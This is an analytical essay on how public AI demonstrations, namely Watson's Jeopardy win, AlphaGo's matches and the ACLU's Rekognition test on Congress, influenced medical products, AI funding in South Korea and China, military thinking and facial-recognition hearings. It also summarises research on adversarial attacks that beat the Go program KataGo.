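IBM hosted the match at its research laboratory on 14 January 2011, a month before it aired. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls an audience of company executives, major clients and his team. Watson won $77,147 over two games, beating the show's most successful contestants, Ken Jennings ($24,000) and Brad Rutter ($21,600), according to Bloomberg's *Watson to seek government work* (2011).

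Watson had also played 55 practice games against top champions and won 71% of them, according to Route Fifty's *IBM's Watson charts new frontiers for computer science* (2011). That means it lost about 16, so a defeat on television would not have been very surprising. Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out beforehand that a few games are too small a sample to measure how well a system answers questions, partly because a handful of large bets can decide the winner.

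The TREC results are more informative. NIST's TREC questions were simpler in form than quiz clues, and entrants had a week to answer 500 of them. IBM's earlier system, PIQUANT, was among the best three to five entrants after a team of four had worked on it for six years. The engineers also tested Watson's software on NIST's questions, and they tested quiz clues on both PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University.

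| System | Accuracy on NIST's questions | Accuracy on quiz clues |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | about 33% | 13% |
| OpenEphyra | 45%, with live web search | under 15% |
| Watson's software in 2008, built for the quiz | about 35% | over 50% |
| The same software, adapted to NIST's questions | over 60% | not given |

The adapted software did better on NIST's questions than the systems designed for them, so IBM had made progress that went beyond the quiz. But without adaptation it was barely better than PIQUANT. To adapt it, the engineers added parts of the two older systems and retrained the ranking model on NIST questions with known answers. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, the software scored 51% before adaptation and 67% after. On this evidence, Watson could move to a new subject if its engineers had a good supply of questions from that subject with trustworthy answers.

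### Playing against Congress

On 28 February 2011, IBM held an untelevised tournament at a Washington hotel for its own employees and congressional staff. Five members of the House of Representatives took part, two in each round. They faced a version of Watson that The Week's *The genius congressman who beat Watson at 'Jeopardy!'* called "slightly slower". Rush Holt of New Jersey, a physicist and former five-time champion on the show, won the first round with $8,600 to Watson's $6,200. Watson won the second with $22,500, against $7,600 for Jim Himes and $6,800 for Jared Polis. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Falls to N.J. Congressman Rush Holt in Mock 'Jeopardy' Round* (2011) reported that Watson earned $40,300 over the three rounds, against the humans' combined $30,000. Holt's victory made the headlines, but one round was even weaker evidence about Watson's ability than the televised match.

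IBM's message that night was about government. Christopher Padilla, its vice president of governmental programs, called the event "more than a trivia contest" in the Associated Press' *NJ congressman tops 'Jeopardy' computer Watson* (2011) and said the technology could help organisations make better decisions. Holt, rather than IBM, brought up medicine. He thought Watson could help with diagnosis and air traffic control, though he told Roll Call's *HOH’s One-Minute Recess* (2011) that he doubted a computer would replace a congressional staffer soon. He also used the publicity to call for more spending on research and science education, which by his own account he had been doing for decades.

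Steven Cooper, chief information officer of the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic arm, drew broader conclusions from the televised match. He told Bloomberg that a version of Watson might "significantly reduce" dangerous situations in the air by letting pilots double-check their decisions, though he thought a Watson in an aircraft was a long way off. He also said the technology might help the Department of Homeland Security to connect clues about terrorist attacks. Finding a written answer to a trivia clue is very weak evidence that a computer can check a pilot's judgement. David Shepler, IBM's programme manager for the quiz, was more careful and said Watson was far from ready for sale to the government and would need tailoring to each agency.

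In 2012 IBM and the insurer WellPoint discussed on Capitol Hill how Watson might help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. KFF Health News' *What Is The Future Of Health Care?* noted that the companies were still working out how to do it. That June, MPR News' *IBM hopes its Watson will become doctor's sidekick* (2012) judged Watson far from able to do the job in a clinical setting. A year later IBM hosted another panel for Congress. The Computing Research Association's *IBM Hosts “Cognitive Computing” Panel to Discuss Power of Supercomputers* (2013) reported that Watson could already sift through 1.5 million patient records and offer treatment options in seconds, which describes its speed but not its accuracy.

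IBM also lobbied to keep Watson outside the rules for medical devices. It argued that Watson was not like a pacemaker and should not need lengthy clinical trials to prove that it was safe and effective, according to Bloomberg's *IBM fights Congress over Watson* (2015). A draft bill in January 2015 would have exempted Watson as "health software", according to Janet Marchibroda of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a former IBM employee, in the Star Tribune's *This medical supercomputer isn't a pacemaker, IBM tells Congress*. This was the most direct attempt to turn Watson's reputation into policy, and it would have removed a requirement for evidence of safety and effectiveness, which the quiz could not provide.

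### $62 million at MD Anderson

One of IBM's first medical partners was the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the public University of Texas. In 2012 it began work on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would use Watson to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients to help doctors offer advice and match patients with clinical trials. The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016 without bringing the system into use.

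By then the project had spent $62.1 million, and university auditors found that it had skirted procurement rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017). Much of the money went to outside consultants. The project moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place, according to a Forbes report quoted by Best Practice AI. Those pilots would have shown whether the system worked outside the hospital that was building it.

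The auditors were reviewing procurement, so they didn't explain what, if anything, was wrong with the technology. Lynda Chin, who led the project, described two problems to the medical news site STAT in 2017, in an investigation that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Medical records are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to extract the facts from them. She also said they had too little data, because even 10,000 lung cancer patients were not enough to find the small groups who respond differently to a treatment.

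Chin had reason to stress the technical difficulties, because the auditors had criticised contracts made under her leadership. IBM had reason to play them down. According to MM&M, it told Forbes that the system's advice agreed with experts 90% of the time and that the system "could have been deployed". That percentage is hard to interpret without details of the cases and the experts. But Chin's account of the reading problem is believable, since patients' records, unlike quiz clues, are not short, edited sentences.

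It is less clear how much the quiz influenced the purchase. IBM's engineers had named health care as a market before the match, and MD Anderson declined to answer STAT's questions. A doctor at another customer, Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, told IBM that the hospital had bought its Watson product "for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision", so a hospital could evidently want Watson's fame without being convinced of its ability.

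### Advice without an answer key

Jupiter bought Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed separately with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it by 2017. Watson had won the quiz by finding candidate answers in text and weighing the evidence for each. In the cancer product, Sloan Kettering doctors decided which treatments the system should recommend for which patients. The software searched the medical literature only for studies to display in support of those recommendations.

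This arrangement could produce odd results. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at a South Korean university hospital, sometimes asked Watson about patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Watson would recommend a drug he normally gave only to patients whose cancer had reached the nodes, and would cite a study of such patients as support.

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described slides from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health. Norden reported that one or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer, using "synthetic" cases (invented patients). The number of cases for the eight cancers he listed ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. In one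 of his examples of unsafe advice, the system recommended bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage.

Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this recommendation came from system testing and did not concern a real patient. The slides mention no harm to patients. The centre also defended the invented cases, saying that it had started with historical records but that treatment standards change too quickly for old records to reflect the newest ones. This is a reasonable argument for inventing some cases, but not for using so few.

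The main problem in moving Watson from the quiz to cancer care was that cancer experts often disagree about the right answer. Every quiz clue had a known answer, so IBM's engineers could train Watson on thousands of examples and measure its errors on new ones. STAT's reporters watched Sloan Kettering doctors choose treatments for patients whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, and one doctor remarked on the lack of evidence. IBM trained Watson on these doctors' preferences rather than on whether patients survived longer.

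Most of the published studies then measured how often Watson agreed with other doctors. The rate reached 96% for some cancers in some countries. At a Danish hospital it was about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy Watson. Measuring agreement was a cheap and useful test for a buyer, but it cannot be used to tell who is right when Watson and a doctor differ, or whether patients do better with Watson's help. In his slides, Norden described these studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He also warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" now that IBM was selling the product worldwide.

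After leaving IBM, Norden told STAT that the company should not have had to run a clinical trial first, because nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is weak because a parachute's failure is obvious at once, whereas a doctor who loses a cancer patient usually can't tell whether another drug would have worked better. Watson's potential benefit was greatest where specialists were scarcest, but doctors there were also the least able to spot a bad recommendation. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

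IBM defended the product in a statement to STAT, which Healthcare Dive summarised. It said it had released 11 software updates in the past year, some of which added national treatment guidelines, and that the product had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. The updates may well have fixed some of the faults described in the slides, which were by then a year old. But the number of patients shows only how widely hospitals used the product, not whether it helped patients.

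### Deep Blue and public money

Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 was as famous as Watson's win, and its best-documented effect was on IBM, which then spent four years and millions of dollars on another public contest. It is unclear whether any government changed its spending or its threat assessments because of Deep Blue. Officials had less reason to act on it than on Watson, because every agency has to answer questions and search documents, and few have a use for a chess program. But practical use can't be the only factor, because AlphaGo's 2016 match did change public budgets, and Go is also a board game.

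## The AlphaGo matches and AI spending in South Korea and China

AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, gave officials a better reason to pay attention than Deep Blue had. Deep Blue won at chess by checking huge numbers of moves on special hardware, with advice from champions built in. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee notes that this was old technology with few uses outside the game. AlphaGo used deep learning, in which layered neural networks learn from examples. Companies were already using the same technique to recognise faces and speech. South Korea announced a trillion-won AI programme two days after AlphaGo beat a Korean champion in March 2016. China published a national AI plan less than two months after AlphaGo beat a Chinese champion in May 2017.

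### Five games in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A Go board has more possible positions than the known universe has atoms, so a computer can't check them all. AlphaGo narrowed the search with policy networks, which picked promising moves, and value networks, which estimated which player was likely to win from a given position. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, explains that DeepMind trained the networks on the games of human experts and then on games AlphaGo played against itself.

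AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the most successful Go professionals of the previous decade, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a $1 million prize. Broadcasters and websites carried the games live, and Kai-Fu Lee puts the Chinese audience alone at more than 280 million. Hyung Gu Lynn, writing when AlphaGo was two games ahead, reported that leading professionals, including Lee Sedol, had predicted an easy human victory. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game.

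Five games were too few to show whether AlphaGo or Lee Sedol was stronger. If they had been equally good, AlphaGo would still have won at least four about 19% of the time. But even one win showed that a machine could beat a top professional. According to Quartz, people had expected that to take another decade as recently as 2014. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, which left little doubt that the program was stronger.

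AlphaGo could only play Go, but its training method carried over to other board games. DeepMind later developed the approach into AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The match therefore gave a ministry some evidence about whether to fund deep learning research, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine could make decisions outside games.

### South Korea's trillion won

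On 17 March 2016, the South Korean government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won (about $863 million) in AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said Koreans were "ironically lucky", because thanks to the "AlphaGo shock" they had "learned the importance of AI before it is too late". Nature reported her speech, and Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* quotes the Nature article at length.

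Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* described the investment as largely a response to Lee Sedol's defeat. Nature was more careful and noted that it was unclear how much of the money was new. The government had already budgeted 138.8 billion won for AI in 2016. If that sum counts towards the trillion, the remaining four years would average

(1,000 − 138.8) / 4 ≈ 215 billion won a year,

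a rise of about 55%. Had the government kept spending at the 2016 rate, it would have spent 694 billion won over the five years anyway. On that baseline the announcement added about 306 billion won, less than a third of the advertised total. This is still a substantial increase, but the match cannot explain the other two-thirds.

The programme's centrepiece was a research institute. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* reports that Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, Naver and the telecoms companies SKT and KT planned to contribute about 3 billion won each. Their total of 18 billion won was small compared with the trillion won. The government promised to pay for core research projects once the companies had set up the institute. Six large companies are unlikely to have agreed on a joint institute in the two days after the last game, so officials had probably been working on it for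 some time. The match gave them a good opportunity to announce it, and perhaps a reason to make it bigger.

Some academics complained that the money was going to industry rather than universities. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* reported more doubts in 2017. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase after the match, but that the country had trained too few engineers and was acting a little late. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a computing professor at KAIST, saw "little change" so far, although he thought government, business and the media had at least begun to recognise AI's importance. Companies were doing more by then. LG had opened an AI laboratory that June, and SK Telecom was working with Seoul National University to train students.

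One Korean headline during the match referred to the "horrifying evolution" of AI, and the Go correspondent of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo described a gloomy night on which many people drank. Newspapers also worried that South Korea was falling behind in an important industry. Such coverage is a poor measure of what the whole population believed, but it shows the pressure on Park to respond quickly. Her speech and the timing are good evidence that the match affected the size or date of the announcement, but the existing budget makes it very unlikely that officials learned from the match that AI mattered.

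### Was it China's "Sputnik moment"?

Kai-Fu Lee argues that AlphaGo's victories affected China much as Sputnik had affected the United States, though he concedes that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, alarmed Americans created NASA and spent heavily on science education. Lee notes that the Chinese government's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan came out less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. The plan, published on 20 July 2017, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year.

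The best testimony comes from two professors who advised the government on the plan. They told the New York Times that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was a Sputnik moment that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, repeats their account and calls the match "one turning point". Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and Quartz also relied on the newspaper's story, so these reports add little independent support. The professors were well placed to know what officials were discussing, but as AI scientists they also stood to benefit from the idea that China urgently needed more AI research.

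Ding nevertheless calls it a myth that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan. His list of official steps and Kania's make it possible to compare the dates with the matches:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The industrial plan Made in China 2025 covers robotics and self-driving cars. The head of the search company Baidu campaigns for a "China Brain" project |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
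| April 2016 | Three agencies issue a robotics plan |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year plan for AI |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science "megaprojects" for 2030, with no separate one for AI |
| October 2016 | The United States publishes a national plan for AI research |
| February 2017 | China adds "AI 2.0" as a sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
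| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes the national plan |

The Ke Jie match came too late to have started the national plan, since AI had already been a megaproject for three months. The 2016 match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible cause. But the three-year plan of May 2016 came only two months after that match and needed four agencies to agree, so they had probably begun drafting it before the match. The July list also included big data and robotics but no AI megaproject, which would be odd if the match had caused an immediate rethink.

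AI clearly became a higher priority between July 2016 and February 2017. That could have been a delayed response to AlphaGo, but Ding finds evidence that officials also used American AI strategy as a reference point. The proposal for AI 2.0 came from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Pan (2016) presented the idea in a journal article, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, which reviewed sixty years of AI research and based its suggestions on China's social needs and its changing information environment.

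Kai-Fu Lee writes that most Americans barely noticed the games in Seoul, yet the Obama administration issued three reports on AI that year. A government could evidently decide that AI needed a national strategy without public alarm over Go, which weakens the claim that China needed a Sputnik moment. The comparison is imperfect because American officials may have followed the match more closely than the public did.

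The plan's contents look more like ordinary Chinese planning than a response to a shock. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, contrast it with the American Moon programme, which had one simple goal. The Chinese plan was closer to a wish list, covering health care for an ageing population, city transport, policing, military command and much else. Its drafters included some phrases only to satisfy rival parts of the bureaucracy. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, notes that ministries and big cities already had AI policies, and sees the plan partly as an attempt by the Ministry of Science and Technology to regain control of AI policy from other agencies. Creemers and colleagues likewise describe the ministry as losing influence and using AI to stay relevant.

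China would probably have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo, but the match likely helped the people who were already arguing for AI and may have brought the plan forward. Many of China's leading computer scientists attended the matches, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so the government's likely advisers knew exactly what had happened.

The Sputnik comparison also suited the people who repeated it. Kai-Fu Lee, who was one of them, ran a venture capital fund in Beijing's technology district. The Council on Foreign Relations used the comparison to argue against cuts to American research, including a 10% cut to the National Science Foundation's AI budget. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) uses policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities to argue that international investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar ways.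 According to American Affairs, Americans later applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to themselves, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025.

### The match China did not show live

Ke Jie played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, at an event that Google organised with Chinese authorities. Censors ordered websites not to broadcast the match live "in any form and without exception", according to the order Kania quotes, but official media still covered the event extensively. Axios interpreted the ban as a way to hide a champion's humiliation and wrote that China had also blocked live coverage of Lee Sedol's defeat. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the audience of 280 million for Lee's match. Kania suggests that censors issued the 2017 order because Google itself was a sensitive subject. The company had pulled out of China in 2010 over censorship and spying,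 its services were still blocked, and many people saw the match as part of its effort to return.

Whichever motive was behind it, the ban makes it unlikely that the second match was used to win public support for the plan. The ban is little evidence of what officials learned, because they could follow the games regardless of what the public was allowed to watch.

### From the board to the battlefield

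In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese-language publications, Kania (2017) reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) held high-level seminars on AlphaGo after Lee Sedol's defeat. Influential Chinese military strategists thought the match showed that AI could do the kind of complex analysis and planning that war requires. One commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander "planning strategies". Some writers expected fighting to become so fast that people could no longer take part in every decision.

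Go differs from war in ways that matter a great deal for this inference. Both players see every stone, while a commander has to guess where the enemy is and may be looking at decoys. The rules of Go define every legal move and determine who has won, but in war an enemy can do something nobody anticipated, and governments may disagree about what would count as victory. AlphaGo could also play itself as often as DeepMind liked, on a simulated board identical to the real one. The PLA has no recent combat experience, and Kania notes that it might struggle even to collect useful data on its own forces and its opponents'.

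Hidden information alone was not an insurmountable barrier for AI, since programs using other methods later beat professional poker players. AlphaGo was also reasonable evidence that AI could be useful in war games, which have fixed rules and are used heavily by the PLA in training and planning. The strategists' mistake was to infer from this that AI could command real forces. In Brooks's terms, they saw the machine perform well at Go and assumed it had the competence of a human strategist who plays Go well.

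It is hard to tell how much this reading affected military policy. The PLA's Joint Staff Department called for AI in command and planning, but Chinese officers had other reasons to want it. They had studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s American project to help commanders predict the results of their choices, and they were following the Pentagon's newer work on AI and robotics. On 28 January 2016, six weeks before the match, the military newspaper PLA Daily ran an article announcing the start of an "intelligentised" military revolution, the PLA's term for one based on AI.

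Some writers, however, warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should choose uses that met actual military needs. Kania thinks commanders who dislike delegating to junior officers might also hesitate to delegate to machines. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts thousands of Chinese articles and reports on AI in warfare, but notes that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentised war. The commentaries are good evidence that AlphaGo impressed military thinkers, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA decided to do.

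### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Later experiments found that programs of this kind had serious weaknesses even at Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opposing program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position into KataGo's network and see how it would respond, but could not see the network's internal settings. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

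The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

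The adversary lost to human amateurs and beat KataGo only because it had found a particular blind spot. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to exploit the blind spot without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

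Other Go programs were vulnerable too, though AlphaGo did not necessarily have exactly the same blind spot as KataGo. People used the ring trick against several other leading programs, and Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. That attacker won 65% of games when the replica examined 800 positions per move.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's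 type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. They trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same defence, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
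| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
| The same defence and attack | A long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same defence, against the last attacker from its own training | A ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped by increasing the computing power needed to find attacks, and the long-ring attack almost stopped working once the defender searched further ahead. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program against any one known attack took little computing power. But the attacker could adapt, often with a small fraction of the computing power the defender had used. The long-ring attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim. The new rings looked only slightly different to a human and were no harder for a human to defend against, but each one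 defeated the program again.

These results matter more for military command than for research budgets. The 2016 match tested AlphaGo against a champion who played good Go, had no copy of the program to practise on, and had only five games to find a flaw. An army would have to expect opponents who deliberately search for flaws, perhaps using a stolen copy or a similar public system that has the same weaknesses.

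## Facial recognition: a test on members of Congress and a federal evaluation

Like the researchers who beat KataGo, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, set out to show a system failing. In July 2018 it used members of Congress as test subjects for facial recognition software that Amazon was selling to police. In December 2019 NIST published a much larger evaluation of how the errors of such software vary with race, sex and age. Legislators and lobbyists quoted both, often to support broader claims than the results justified.

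### 28 false matches for $12.33

The ACLU tested Rekognition, a service that Amazon offered to the public as well as to police. In a test that cost $12.33, its staff loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched them for the faces of all 535 members of Congress. In *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) reported that the software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. They were 15 Democrats, including the civil rights leader John Lewis, and 13 Republicans.

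The ACLU's test was a staged demonstration, because the ACLU wanted a moratorium on police use of facial recognition and chose the subjects, the settings and the date. But it was better evidence than most demonstrations, since the ACLU searched for every member of Congress, reported the total, kept Amazon's default settings, and said that an independent expert had verified the result.

Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That is about 11 people, compared with the five or six expected if Rekognition's error rate were the same for everyone. An imbalance at least this large would occur by chance between 1% and 2% of the time, so the test was fairly good evidence that the error rates differed, though it was too small to show by how much. Gizmodo Australia misread the figure and reported 39% as the error rate for non-white members. The actual rate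 was about 10% (11 of some 107 members), compared with 4% for everyone else.

### What an 80% threshold means

A face recognition program converts each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and gives the pair a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the program declares a match if the score reaches it. A declared match between photographs of two different people is a false match, or false positive. If the photographs show the same person but the score is below the threshold, the program has missed a match, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

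Amazon gives its scores as percentages, but *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that they only rank possible matches within one system. A threshold of 80% does not mean that 80% of the matches are right. The ACLU's test made 25,000 comparisons for each of 535 members, or about 13.4 million in total, and Rekognition made roughly two false matches per million. Because there were so many comparisons per member, that rate was enough to give about 5% of members a false match.

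Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the threshold too low. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photos of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. A day after the test, Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's AI work in cloud computing, recommended 99%. Wood also reported that Amazon had repeated the search with a database 30 times larger and found no false matches. At the ACLU's setting, if each comparison had the same independent chance of error, the share of members with at least one false match in a database that size would have been about

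1 − (1 − 0.0000021)^750,000 ≈ 79%.

Amazon was therefore right that the threshold matters a great deal. The consumer website Comparitech later got a similar result with 1,429 British politicians. Rekognition falsely matched an average of 73 of them at an 80% threshold and none at 95%. But a count of false matches leaves out the correct matches a program misses, and a program that never reported a match would also have no false ones. Police who raise the threshold to 99% need to know how many real suspects the program will fail to identify.

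The ACLU replied that 80% was Amazon's own default, that the software never asked customers what they were using it for, and that Amazon's website showed the same setting for verifying people by their faces. Amazon's advice had also been inconsistent, as POGO and ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* both set out:

| Date | Threshold | Source of the figure |
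|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 85% | Amazon's joint blog post with an Oregon sheriff's office on searching arrest photos |
| July 2018 | 80% | Rekognition's default |
| 26 July 2018 | 95% | Amazon's spokesperson, for police |
| 27 July 2018 | 99% | Wood's blog post, for police |
| Early 2019 | None | The Oregon sheriff's office's actual practice |

The last row considerably weakens Amazon's objection. The sheriff's office had Rekognition return the five closest faces however low their scores, a setup Amazon had helped design. With no threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the database returns five wrong candidates. The ACLU had therefore tested the software under a stricter setting than the sheriff's office used.

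In that arrangement, an innocent person depends on the officer who looks at the five faces to reject a false match. Amazon argued in its defence in Wood (2018), *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, that police almost always used the software to narrow the field for human judgement. The ACLU's test didn't include that step, so it couldn't measure how often a false match would lead to a wrongful stop or arrest. Amazon's rerun couldn't measure this either.

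### What NIST measured

NIST had been testing face recognition for years and reporting demographic differences in one-to-one matching since 2017. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US arrests, border crossings, and applications for visas and immigration benefits.

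Grother and colleagues tested algorithms on two tasks. In one-to-one verification, the algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a traveller's face has to match a passport. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database for a face, as in the ACLU's test. In one verification experiment, they compared 442,019 photographs with 441,517 photographs of other people, so any match was false. The people in both sets were born in 24 countries. Each algorithm produced 195 billion scores, which the researchers sorted by the age, sex and country of birth of the two people compared.

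Grother and colleagues kept the threshold the same for everyone, because almost all real systems do. Many academic studies instead adjust the threshold for each group until the false match rates are equal and then compare missed matches, which hides the difference in false match rates that Grother and colleagues were looking for. They also showed that pairing people at random makes a program look safer than it is. Two women of the same age from the same country are more likely to produce a false match than two people picked at random from the whole collection, and a real impostor would probably choose someone similar.

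False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photographs, they were highest for people born in East Asia and in East and West Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. The rate of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three, and in the arrest photographs it was lowest for Black people.

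Some of the most accurate search algorithms had differences in false positives between demographic groups that were too small to detect. One came from the French company Idemia, which had publicly described how it achieved this. Grother and colleagues therefore advised anyone running a system to find out about their own algorithm. They refused to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

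Amazon's system was not among the 189 algorithms NIST tested. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* said that Rekognition ran across many of the company's own servers and could not be downloaded for outside testing. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, told Congress that a company of Amazon's size could surely have found a way to take part. NIST's format did exclude a common kind of product. Carrier Management (2019) noted that the agency tested algorithms detached from the cloud, which differ from what companies sell. The evaluation also left out images from the internet and video surveillance, and human review of the results. So the larger and more careful study could neither confirm nor refute the ACLU's finding about Rekognition.

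### Letters, hearings and bans

The ACLU's choice of subjects got lawmakers' attention. On the day it published, Lewis and Representative Jimmy Gomez wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to demand a meeting, and Senator Ed Markey and two other representatives sent questions, all five of them among the 28. By February 2019, Gomez was one of several members of the House oversight committee who wanted a hearing, according to Biometric Update.

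The committee held hearings in May and June 2019 and in January 2020. At the January hearing, Gomez said that the issue "was not even on my radar" until the ACLU test (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, 2020, transcript). This is unusually direct evidence that a demonstration changed a legislator's priorities, especially as Gomez had written to Amazon the same day as the test.

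The evidence that the test caused the hearings is weaker. The committee had already examined police use of facial recognition in 2017 and heard that the technology misidentified women and minorities more often. Its chairman in 2019, Elijah Cummings, had a different reason for his interest. At the first hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), he described how Baltimore police had used the technology to find and arrest people protesting the death of Freddie Gray in 2015. The Congressional Black Caucus had also written to Bezos before the ACLU published its results. The test probably made existing concern more urgent and gave some members a personal stake.

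San Francisco had banned its own government from using facial recognition before the May 2019 hearing, so NIST's December report cannot have prompted that ban. The ACLU test could have contributed, but Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, attributed the local bans to the technology's invasiveness. A city worried about the police tracking everyone would have reason to ban even an accurate system.

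NIST's work also influenced purchasing, though less visibly. In June 2019 an FBI official told the committee that the bureau was adopting an algorithm from NIST's tests because it was more accurate than the existing one, according to IAPP's *At House hearing, lawmakers want answers on facial recognition from TSA, FBI*. NIST's demographic report was then the main evidence at the January 2020 hearing, where the new chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, promised legislation.

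### Two ways to quote the same report

At that hearing, Maloney said the ACLU test had misidentified three committee members, and that this "shows this technology is not ready for primetime". The test had shown that Rekognition could make false matches at its default setting, but it provided no evidence about other companies' systems. Gomez went further and called the technology "fundamentally flawed".

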